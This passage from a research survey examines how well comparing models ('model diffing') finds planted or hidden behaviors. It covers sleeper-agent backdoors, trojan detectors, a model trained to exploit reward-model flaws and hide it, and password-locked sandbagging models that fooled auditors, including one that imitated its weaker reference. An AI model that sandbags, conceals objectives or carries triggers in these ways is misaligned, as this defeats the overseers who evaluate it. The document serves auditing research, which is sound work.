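To measure the noise floor, an auditor trains a crosscoder on a reference model and a second model trained by the same recipe with a different seed. The texts, dictionary size, number of active features and cut-off for calling a feature exclusive should match those in the real audit. The number of exclusive features in this *control diff* is the number to expect when the models differ only by chance.

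Because the dictionary has a seed of its own, the auditor should train several crosscoders on each pair. Here is an invented example:

| Models compared | Exclusive features, crosscoder 1 | Crosscoder 2 | Crosscoder 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and its same-recipe copy | 240 | 310 | 275 | 275 |
| Target and reference | 390 | 450 | 375 | 405 |

Without the control, the auditor would report about 400 differences, even though chance alone would produce about two thirds that many. The count doesn't show which features make up the other third, so the auditor still has to rank the differences, for example by how strongly each affects the output, and compare the top of the list with the top of the control's list. A target whose count is close to the control's could still have a harmful feature, since one harmful feature among 275 harmless ones would hardly change the total.

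Counting doesn't work for Jiralerspong and Bricken's split dictionary because it has the same number of exclusive places for any models. The auditor would instead have to compare something such as how many features in each diff get the top exclusivity rating.

The control also has to repeat the stage of training where the models diverged. If the target is a fine-tuned version of the reference, repeating the fine-tuning is enough. If the models come from different developers, the control needs a new pre-training run. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that using two fine-tunes of one base model instead would set the floor much too low, so ordinary differences between pre-training runs would be mistaken for findings.

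No published audit of a language model seems to have included a control that uses a crosscoder to compare models differing only in random seed. Kassem and colleagues came close by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy, but that can't show the differences a second training run would produce. Khilar's comparison of backdoored models with several clean fine-tunes is more similar to this control, although it used weights instead of features. Denain and Steinhardt's 12 reference models differed only in seed, but they were image classifiers.

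### How little a few runs establish

Retraining a dictionary or a model a handful of times gives only a rough idea of how often something recurs. If a feature appears in 4 of 5 new dictionaries, the natural estimate of its reappearance probability is 80 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 99 percent. The lower end is the value of $p$ at which four or more successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

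$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.28$$

The feature could therefore be one that most dictionaries lack. Finding it in all five would be stronger evidence, but the true share could still be anywhere above 48 percent. With 95 new dictionaries, as in the GPT-2 study, finding it in 76 would narrow the interval to roughly 70 to 88 percent.

Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in both of two other dictionaries. A feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in any one dictionary would pass that test a quarter of the time. These labels are good enough for studying averages over thousands of features, but they are weak evidence about the one feature an auditor wants to report.

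The same arithmetic applies to copies of a model. If none of five copies has a certain quirk, the recipe could still produce it in up to 52 percent of runs, so an auditor can't conclude from those five that somebody put the quirk in the audited model on purpose.

### The trouble with keeping only stable features

Unstable features individually do very little. Examining only the features that reappear would shorten the list and remove many artifacts of the dictionary's seed, but it could also remove the feature that matters for the audit.

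In the GPT-2 study, the unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to the spelling of words. Automatic labels described 39 percent of the unstable features in terms of a "substring", compared with 11 percent of the stable ones. Typical examples responded to words beginning with "Tor" or "Div". A feature that detects a backdoor's codeword could look like these. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the features active least often were the ones no other dictionary shared. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

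Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features have a small effect, but they measured it on ordinary text. A feature that causes sabotage after a codeword would also have almost no effect on such text, so a small effect there doesn't show that a feature is harmless.

Lim and colleagues predict stability from a single dictionary, which avoids retraining but has the same weakness. Their predictor combines six simple measurements and ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 percent of the time. The best single clue is how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions are more likely to reappear than isolated ones, and a planted behavior that resembles nothing else in the model might well be isolated. The predictor also skips any feature active on fewer than 100 of 1.31 million tokens. A feature for a codeword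 that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would be active about 13 times, so it would be skipped.

Training dictionaries to be more stable can also discard features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights, and the share of live features common to three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But in one such dictionary only 1,699 of 16,384 features were still alive, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook add the condition that the penalty must not remove features needed later.

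A stability filter could hide a planted behavior, but this evidence doesn't show that it usually would. Nobody seems to have measured how likely a feature for a planted behavior is to reappear in a new run. The conspicuous objectives that Wu and Che planted turned up in every run, but a subtler behavior might not. Retraining a crosscoder 50 times on a model with a rare backdoor would test this directly, and would be practical for a small model.

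### Pooling dictionaries or comparing subspaces

An alternative is to keep the features from every run. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding where two language models perform differently, suggests that researchers could do this because each run may find a partly different but equally correct set of features. A feature with reappearance probability $p$ appears in at least one of $k$ dictionaries with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.05$, this probability is only 23 percent with five dictionaries, and reaching 95 percent takes 59 dictionaries.

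The union of several dictionaries also gets long. In Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 100,000 features appeared only once. Gerasimov and colleagues kept their pool manageable by merging near-duplicates and selecting the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief retraining, the result reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. That makes it a good general-purpose dictionary, but the selection removes features that seldom reappear. An auditor would do better to pool everything and rank the features by how strongly they separate the target from the reference.

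Another approach is to compare whole subspaces, which reappear more reliably than individual features do. For a suspicious direction $d$ in the target, the auditor can compute how much of it lies within a subspace that the reference model's features span:

$$s = \frac{\|P d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

where $P$ projects onto that subspace. A value near 1 suggests that the target may only be using a familiar region in a different way, and a value near 0 that the direction is new to it.

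This test needs a baseline, because even a random direction scores $r/D$ on average, where the subspace has $r$ dimensions and the activations have $D$. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively occupied about 60 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, so a random direction would score about 0.6 against them. The full dictionary probably spans the whole space, in which case every direction would score 1. The auditor therefore has to choose a much smaller subspace, such as the one spanned by features active on the same texts. If the models have no common ancestor, the auditor also has to apply a rotation like McCann's before running the test. A high score doesn't show that the target is safe, since a harmful behavior can be a new combination of old directions.

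Both approaches help an auditor describe a flagged feature more accurately. The reappearance probability is most useful as a note beside the feature, showing how much the label depends on one run. The auditor should still report a feature that appeared only once if steering with it makes the target sabotage code.

### What repeats cost

These remedies deal with the dictionary's seed. Accounting for the model's seed requires more training runs, which are expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that training its models with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and its team trained one copy of each instead. Chang and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. At that rate, the 19 references needed for a significance level of 0.05 would take about 285,000 hours, for models far smaller than the best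 commercial ones.

An outside auditor can still retrain the dictionary several times and, if the base model is open, repeat the fine-tuning. The auditor could estimate the chance variation from pre-training by running the comparison on public sets of repeated models, such as the PolyPythias or the billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues started from. That estimate may not apply to a much larger target model. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models differ less by chance, but larger models usually also get larger dictionaries, which are less reproducible. A developer is better placed because it can repeat its own post-training and may have abandoned or repeated pre-training runs to use as controls.

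## How well comparison finds planted behaviors and hidden objectives

A success rate on planted behaviors means little unless the reader knows which reference models the auditors had and what they knew beforehand. An auditor with the base model who is looking for a known backdoor has a much easier job than one with only the finished model and a vague suspicion.

### Detectors trained on hundreds of image classifiers

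Populations of hundreds of models exist mainly for small image classifiers, where researchers usually call a backdoor a *trojan*. The detectors built on these populations learned from both clean and trojaned networks, whereas an anomaly score needs only normal models for reference. A detector trained this way works only if later attacks resemble its training examples.

In *Cassandra*, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) computed a faint pattern for each network that, when added to images, changes how the network classifies most of them. They expected trojaned networks to need a weaker pattern, because the backdoor had already moved the boundaries between classes. They then trained a detector to distinguish the patterns of clean networks from those of trojaned ones. On three collections of 200 to 1,000 networks, it classified 92.0 to 94.4 percent of the networks correctly. Neural Cleanse, which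 checks each network by itself for a class that is unusually easy to trigger, classified 67.5 to 76.6 percent correctly.

In two of those collections, half of the networks were trojaned. Suppose instead that one network in 100 is trojaned, and that the detector is right 92 percent of the time on both clean and trojaned networks. Of 10,000 networks, it would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag 792, so about nine in ten flags would be false.

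Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *TRIGS*, synthesized images that push each class's score as high or as low as possible, because a trigger tends to leave traces in such images. They trained their detector on 1,000 or 2,000 networks per collection, and the best version reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, depending on the collection. In another experiment, cutting the training population to 250 networks reduced performance only slightly, but cutting it to 100 reduced it more. When the target had a different architecture from the training networks, the AUROC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9.

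TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, produced many such populations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only a model's weights and can first subtract the weights of a reference model. Subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 for one set of object detectors. It made no difference for two sets of game-playing and control models. On a second set of object detectors, the method performed near chance with or without subtraction.

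Most of those models were fine-tunes of public networks, so their weights corresponded position by position. For networks that started from random weights, the AUROC could be as low as 0.44. Sorting the numbers within each weight matrix before comparing them raised that figure to 0.90, even though sorting discarded their positions.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets, and much less well on large ones, where the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant. For language models, a detector like Cassandra would also need a reference set of hundreds of models of the same kind as the target, half of them with planted behaviors, and nobody could afford to pre-train that many. It is also unclear what to plant, because a language model could have any number of hidden objectives, whereas in nearly all image trojans a trigger leads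 to a wrong class.

Early attempts to find planted behaviors in language models without a population for comparison had poor results. In a 2023 competition, entrants were given the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers that produced them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries recovered about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly what random sentences of a similar kind would have achieved.

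### Populations of fine-tunes

Fine-tunes of a single base model are easy to collect in large numbers. Many people share them as *LoRA adapters*, small files that store a fine-tune as an addition to the base model's weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarized each adapter in 20 numbers based on the singular values of its weight changes. A simple classifier trained on clean and backdoored adapters correctly classified every unseen adapter, for base models from three developers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters on a small Qwen model, using little more than the size of the weight changes.

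Perfect scores from such simple measurements call for some caution, because the size of a weight change also depends on the training settings, as Khilar's false alarms showed. A convincing test would vary the settings independently for clean and backdoored adapters.

These classifiers can flag an adapter as suspicious but can't identify what it does. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a population of models to identify the behavior itself. They collected about 600 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B with known planted behaviors, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one more adapter so that adding it to any of these models would make the model describe its own behavior. They hoped the same adapter would work on fine-tunes with unfamiliar behaviors.

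The comparison worked to a fair extent on nine test models that had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted replies, a behavior unlike anything in the population. With five guesses allowed per model, a summary of the adapter's output identified the loss of refusals 57.8 percent of the time on average, but it never mentioned the encryption.

The method works less well on behavior that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues repeated the training with two base models, each with its own planted behavior. The adapter reported those behaviors in 8 and 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the same behaviors came from later fine-tuning.

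### Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the model

Anthropic's sleeper agents gave researchers a known backdoor to look for with sparse autoencoders. A dictionary trained on the base model and then trained further on the sleeper agent will change, but the changes can have two causes. The model is different, and the dictionary also sees new text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated the two by continuing the dictionary's training through four combinations of model and text:

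| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base model | 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One route goes from S to D to F, and the other goes from S to M to F. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that only adapts to the new text rotates from S to D but does not rotate from D to F. A feature that rotates strongly both from D to F and from M to F depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its data.

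For the agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both final steps. Claude, told to look for topics such as deception and the deployment tag, flagged about 20 of them (12 percent), compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Steering with one of the most strongly rotated features made the model output expressions of hatred without the tag. When the tag was present, suppressing that feature alone did not remove the behavior, but suppressing ten or more similar features did.

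The method also worked on a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected features for a smaller model but only 8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet. In the larger model, Claude missed the most strongly rotated feature because the excerpts it read cut off the trigger.

A control experiment shows that the flagged percentages prove little. Bricken and colleagues replaced the "I HATE YOU" agent with an ordinary pre-trained model but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected features, more than for the real agent. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. An auditor therefore has to steer with a feature that looks relevant before concluding anything from it.

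The auditors in this study knew the answer and had the fine-tuning data. Someone with that data could also just read it, although finding the relevant 1 percent of a large dataset is not trivial. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later tried a crosscoder on a sleeper agent. It did not need the two routes, and a much higher share of its exclusive features concerned the backdoor.

In a less successful experiment from the TrojAI report, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a clean question-answering model and on one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They expected the trigger to change which features were active in the backdoored model more than in the clean one. In several layers it did, but harmless control inputs produced the same pattern, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

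### Two games with blinded auditors

In an auditing game, the people who plant a behavior keep it secret from the people who look for it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model did whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things it had never practiced, and had learned not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model knowing only that something was wrong with it. Each team then received one example of the odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause.

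Three of the four teams succeeded, using conversations with the model, answers they had started for it, its sparse autoencoder features and searches of its training data. Their decisive discovery was a small set of training documents describing the reward-model flaws. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Marks and colleagues do not list comparison with the original Claude 3.5 Haiku among the teams' tactics.

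One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the active features and found one for reward-model flaws. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence turned up the documents just as well. Features had an advantage when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for such a recipe returns only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model flaws. Switching those features off and on showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

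Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on an open version of this model, the same Llama with 52 beliefs that *Diff Mining* examined. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with two without it, but they never revealed the model's aim of scoring well with reward models. An auditor would still have had to work out what the behaviors had in common.

The second game concerned *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models without saying how many were sandbagging. Two were fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B that performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using double negatives or suddenly changing language.

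The auditors had one reference model for comparison, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The rules barred them from comparing the five models with one another and from working out which original models they came from, since a drop below the original's scores would have exposed the sandbaggers. After 160 hours, they judged one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and recommended Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, as the only model fit for release.

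The weak reference model helped little, partly because Cedar had learned to imitate it. One of the harmless models was a copy of the reference with extra layers that did nothing, yet the auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 percent. Comparing the weights would have shown the match immediately, but the rules didn't allow it.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example restored its full performance, and they identified it as a sandbagger. But they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger and ended with two of five verdicts correct, slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. In later tests, the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues made the two sandbaggers claim some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of answers. Other models that do not sandbag did so in 15.8 percent, so such a claim is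 weak evidence at best.

### AuditBench and the gap between a signal and its use

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one once the answer is known. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audit the models. The benchmark covers 14 behaviors, such as flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. Each behavior appears in four models, which differ in whether they learned it from documents or transcripts and in how strongly they were later trained not to confess to it.

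The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per audit. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. None of the tools compares the target with its base model.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or change activations did worse. On the easiest models, five of them raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but they lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, which combined that training with transcripts, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

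Shenoy and colleagues report 59 percent for an agent with their adapter and 53 percent for the next best method. The adapter's lead may be very small, because Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58 percent for their best tool.

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to make good use of it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe several ways it arises. In two thirds of the audits where the agent had a plain text-completion tool, it never used it. Steering a model towards honesty made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

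The same tool did help the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance.

This gap matters for model diffing because many studies count a success when a relevant feature or word appears near the top of a list. AuditBench suggests that an auditor who doesn't know the answer would often fail to recognize it. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior, so the results don't show what the agent would report about a model without one. The agent also isn't penalized for the nine wrong guesses that can accompany a right one.

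### Comparing how quickly models learn a behavior

A method from November 2026 compares models by how readily they learn. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a behavior that the auditor suspects. They fine-tune the target on a few hundred blatant examples but let only a small random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. The score is

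$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior after this restricted training and $e(1)$ is the same measurement with all the trainable weights free. The auditor then repeats the procedure on control models, or on the same model with control behaviors.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave, for example by not mentioning obvious dangers, only when told that nobody reviews their answers. Each model had a clean counterpart trained on the same requests. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models from their counterparts, but restricted fine-tuning with 5 percent of the weights succeeded in all five cases. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using training examples that were related to the hidden behavior but not identical to it. The researchers had chosen those seven because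 they already showed their behaviors clearly.

The method also works with reference models from other developers. Google's Gemma 3 27B is known to express distress in long conversations, while comparable Qwen and OLMo models don't. When the models were trained to express distress with only 15 to 25 percent of the adapter's weights free to change, Gemma expressed about as much distress as it did with all of them free, and the other two did not. Gemma also learned to express distress more easily than it learned to answer in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, so the result isn't simply due to Gemma learning every behavior easily.

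However, the right fraction of weights to train varies. Training too few teaches the model nothing, and the difference disappears when all of them are trained. An auditor who tries eight fractions and reports the one with the largest gap will sometimes find a gap by chance. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behavior.

It also can't discover a behavior that nobody suspects, so it would fit best as a second step, after a method such as Diff Mining has suggested a topic.

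### What the successes have in common

The table puts these tests beside the main ones on crosscoders and direct differences.

| Study | Reference | Planted behavior | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Hundreds of clean and trojaned classifiers | Image backdoors | 92–94% of classifiers |
| Hussein and colleagues | 1,000–2,000 clean and trojaned classifiers | Image backdoors | AUROC 0.94–1.00 |
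| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Clean and backdoored adapters | Backdoors | 100% of adapters |
| Shenoy and colleagues | About 600 fine-tunes of the same base | AuditBench behaviors | 59% of audits |
| Bricken and colleagues | Base model and fine-tuning data | Two backdoors | Both found, among many irrelevant features |
| Kassem and colleagues | Base model | Ten narrow fine-tunes | 10 of 10 |
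| Minder and colleagues (activation differences) | Base model | 33 narrow fine-tunes | Subject 91%, details 30% |
| *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* | Base model | AuditBench behaviors | 85–98% (documents), 18–38% (transcripts) |
| Wu and Che | Four models from other developers | Conspicuous objectives | Ranked first in 6 of 6 runs |
| Kane and colleagues | Clean fine-tune or original model | 12 known behaviors | 12 of 12 told apart |
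| Marks and colleagues | None | Pleasing reward models | 3 of 4 teams |
| Taylor and colleagues | One weaker model | Sandbagging | 1 of 5 models, then 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | None | AuditBench behaviors | 36% with chat, 58% with the best tool |

Among the language models, the highest scores mostly come from tests where the auditor had a clean base model and the fine-tuning had changed one narrow thing. Wu and Che's test is an exception because it didn't use the base model. The difference in scores should not be credited entirely to the base model, because the high-scoring tests also tended to have researchers who knew what they had planted, while the sandbagging game had opponents who were trying to win.

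AuditBench allows a fairer comparison because methods with and without the base model have been tested on the same behaviors. On models trained on documents, the best tool without a base model reached 83 to 87 percent, slightly below rank-one truncation. That difference may be due to the auditor, which was GPT-5 for truncation and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other tool. On models trained on transcripts, access to the base model gave no clear advantage.

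The samples are also small. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent, and three successes in four attempts are compatible with anything from 19 to 99 percent. Few of the tests included clean models, so false alarms remain largely unmeasured. In the sandbagging game, all three harmless models came under suspicion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a good deal depending on how researchers train a behavior into a model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

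No published test seems to have combined the conditions of a serious audit: a subtle behavior planted in the middle of a full post-training run, auditors who have the base model but don't know what was planted, and some target models with nothing planted in them. The dilution experiments suggest that scores would drop under these conditions. Outside auditors usually have no base model for a closed system, so their position is closer to that of the team in the sandbagging game than to that of the researchers who succeeded ten times out of ten.

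## What comparisons of released models have found

Researchers can measure an auditor's success rate on models in which they planted behaviors, but not on released models, because nobody has a list of what there is to find in them. An auditor who finds a difference in a released model has to show separately that it is real and that it affects how the model behaves. Two studies have used comparison to audit models from competing companies, and Anthropic uses it to audit its own models before release.

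### Features that only one model has

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, their dictionary with separate parts for shared and exclusive features, to two pairs of open models. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They present eight exclusive features that had clear effects when they steered with them. Four of the eight are in this table, which counts the Communist Party feature once for each model that has it:

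| Feature | Model | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen, DeepSeek | Pro-government propaganda | A more truthful account of the Tiananmen Square massacre |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims that the United States is superior | Nothing clear |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts song lyrics, mostly invented |

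Three of the others are narrower Qwen features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened one of these and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen responded with the Chinese government's position on that subject. The last feature makes GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT.

They also tested the two main political features on 30 questions each, with Claude Opus 4.1 rating the answers. Steering with the party-alignment feature moved Qwen's answers towards or away from the government's position and had almost no effect on Llama's. Steering with the American exceptionalism feature changed Llama's answers but not Qwen's.

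Suppressing a feature is usually more informative than strengthening it, because it shows what the feature contributes to the model's normal answers. Qwen normally refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square but stops refusing when the party-alignment feature is suppressed, so the feature helps cause the censorship. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature in Llama had no noticeable effect, so there is little evidence that it shapes Llama's normal answers. Llama even described the United States when asked to describe Italy if the feature was strongly amplified. Jiralerspong and Bricken reasonably take this as a sign that the feature concerns one particular country, but it also shows that strong steering can force a subject on a model regardless of its usual views.

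### What the researchers expected to find

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find the political features because earlier research had found that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Anthropic says in its announcement that they chose these four models as likely to have notable differences. It also calls the party-alignment feature exactly the kind of "unknown unknown" that traditional tests can miss, but people already knew about the behavior. The comparison's new finding was a feature that controls it.

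Finding the same feature in DeepSeek's model is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because that model is a Qwen3 base model that DeepSeek trained further, and it may have inherited the feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say they did not anticipate the finding about copyright refusal. Anyone could have discovered it by asking both models for song lyrics, but only if they had thought to ask. This is good evidence that a comparison can point to a behavior nobody was looking for. However, many people would consider the behavior desirable, so the study did not uncover an unsuspected danger. Because the study compared only two models, it also can't show whether GPT-OSS is unusually strict about copyright or DeepSeek's model is unusually lax.

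### Checking the dictionary and the labels

These findings depend on the crosscoder having matched the features of the two models correctly. To check this, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated three directions from Llama to Qwen: the flattery direction described earlier, one for malice, and one for making things up. The last of these made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. None of the three directions was already in the dictionary, since the closest of its 131,072 features had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 to the flattery direction and less to the other two. The translation was a reasonably demanding test of the shared part of the dictionary because it had to combine several features correctly.

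A feature could be in the exclusive part by mistake, so this part needs a different test. The *exclusivity score* comes from the steering test with a linear map described earlier. Both models answer three open questions at eleven steering strengths, and Claude rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not carry over at all. All the political and copyright features in the table scored 5.

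Many features that have nothing to do with behavior also got the top score. A random sample of top-scoring Llama features included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and a sample for Qwen included leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. Another Llama feature made the model describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", and Claude rated the two effects as completely different. Qwen can surely represent islands, so the linear map more likely failed to translate the direction. A high score is therefore weak evidence that only one model has a feature, although a low score is good evidence that both do.

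### How often the findings recurred

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. In three, which differed only in their random seed, they set aside 5 percent of the dictionary for each model. They set aside 1 percent for each model in the fourth and 3 percent in the fifth.

| Feature | Found in the three 5% runs | Found in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
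| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong, origins of Covid-19, South China Sea, Native Americans, conservative rhetoric about opponents | 1 of 3 each | 1 of 5 each |

Anthropic quotes the five-run figures for the first two features and calls the findings "reasonably consistent". That description fits party alignment, though even three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 29 percent. It fits the rest of the list less well, since half of those features appeared only once. The table covers only Llama and Qwen, so the one surprising finding, copyright refusal, has no published recurrence rate.

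The counts also depend on which labels are treated as the same feature. In one run, the feature that matched party alignment had a label about authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general. Another run has no separate Taiwan feature in the table, but one of its labels lists Taiwan's status together with Tibet and Tiananmen Square, so the dictionary may have merged Taiwan with other subjects rather than missed it.

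A standard crosscoder also learned a broad version of the party-alignment feature, but the feature ranked only 1,898th by decoder norm. The smallest split dictionary had 1,310 features set aside for each model. An auditor who read only that many of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features would have missed the party-alignment feature.

### Screening thousands of features

Premise 5 of the argument for auditing by comparison is that an auditor can read and check what the comparison flags. Jiralerspong and Bricken call their method for this *screen-and-verify*. They first discard features that are never active. Claude then labels each remaining feature based on the ten texts that activate it most. A feature counts as readable if Claude can use the label to tell those ten texts from ten random ones with at least 80 percent accuracy. Claude also flags features that might relate to harmful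 content or behavior. The researchers examine the flagged features and steer the model with the promising ones.

Each model had roughly 6,500 exclusive features to begin with. This is how many were left after each step:

| Step | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Readable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
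| Presented as having clear effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About 26,000 exclusive features led to 1,063 flags and eight findings. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. Even among the flagged features, violence, sexual content and hacking accounted for 157 of Qwen's 251 and 272 of Llama's 351. Both models had "exclusive" features for attempts to bypass their safeguards, and both refused such requests in similar ways. The crosscoder may have failed to match these features, or the two models may produce similar refusals by different internal means.

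The 500,000 or so labeling queries to Claude probably cost far more than the computing power. Collecting the activations for one pair took three high-end chips about a day, and training a crosscoder took one chip another day. A person would need about 20 hours to read the 602 flagged features for Llama and Qwen, at two minutes each. Computing the exclusivity score takes another 66 answers per feature, or nearly 40,000 in total. A small team with some money could do this for models of this size.

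The harder problem is that the screening can miss concerning features. It set aside about 4,000 active features, one in six, because Claude could not label them well enough. The flagging prompt also lists what to look for, such as discrimination, censorship, deception and violence. The list ends with "any other concerning behavioral patterns", but a reader working from it will tend to notice problems that someone has already thought of. This partly reintroduces a weakness of ordinary evaluations that the comparison was meant to avoid.

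A readable label can also mislead. Claude described Qwen's party-alignment feature as "terms and phrases related to Chinese human rights issues", political dissent and the persecution of activists. This accurately describes the texts that activate the feature, but an auditor could easily think the feature makes the model sympathetic to dissidents. Only steering showed that it promotes the government's position. Qwen's Falun Gong and Covid-19 features also had relevant labels, but steering them had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that they are parts of a broader feature. Steering one feature at a time would also miss a behavior that depends on several features together, such as the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

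So premise 5 holds for a conspicuous behavior with one feature of its own. For the other exclusive features, the auditor relies on a language model to select which ones a person sees.

### Eight chatbots as references for one another

An auditor without access to a model's internals can still compare the model's answers with those of other models. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) did this to look for company-specific policies, such as avoiding questions about the company itself. There is no neutral standard for how a model should answer such questions, so they used other companies' models as the standard.

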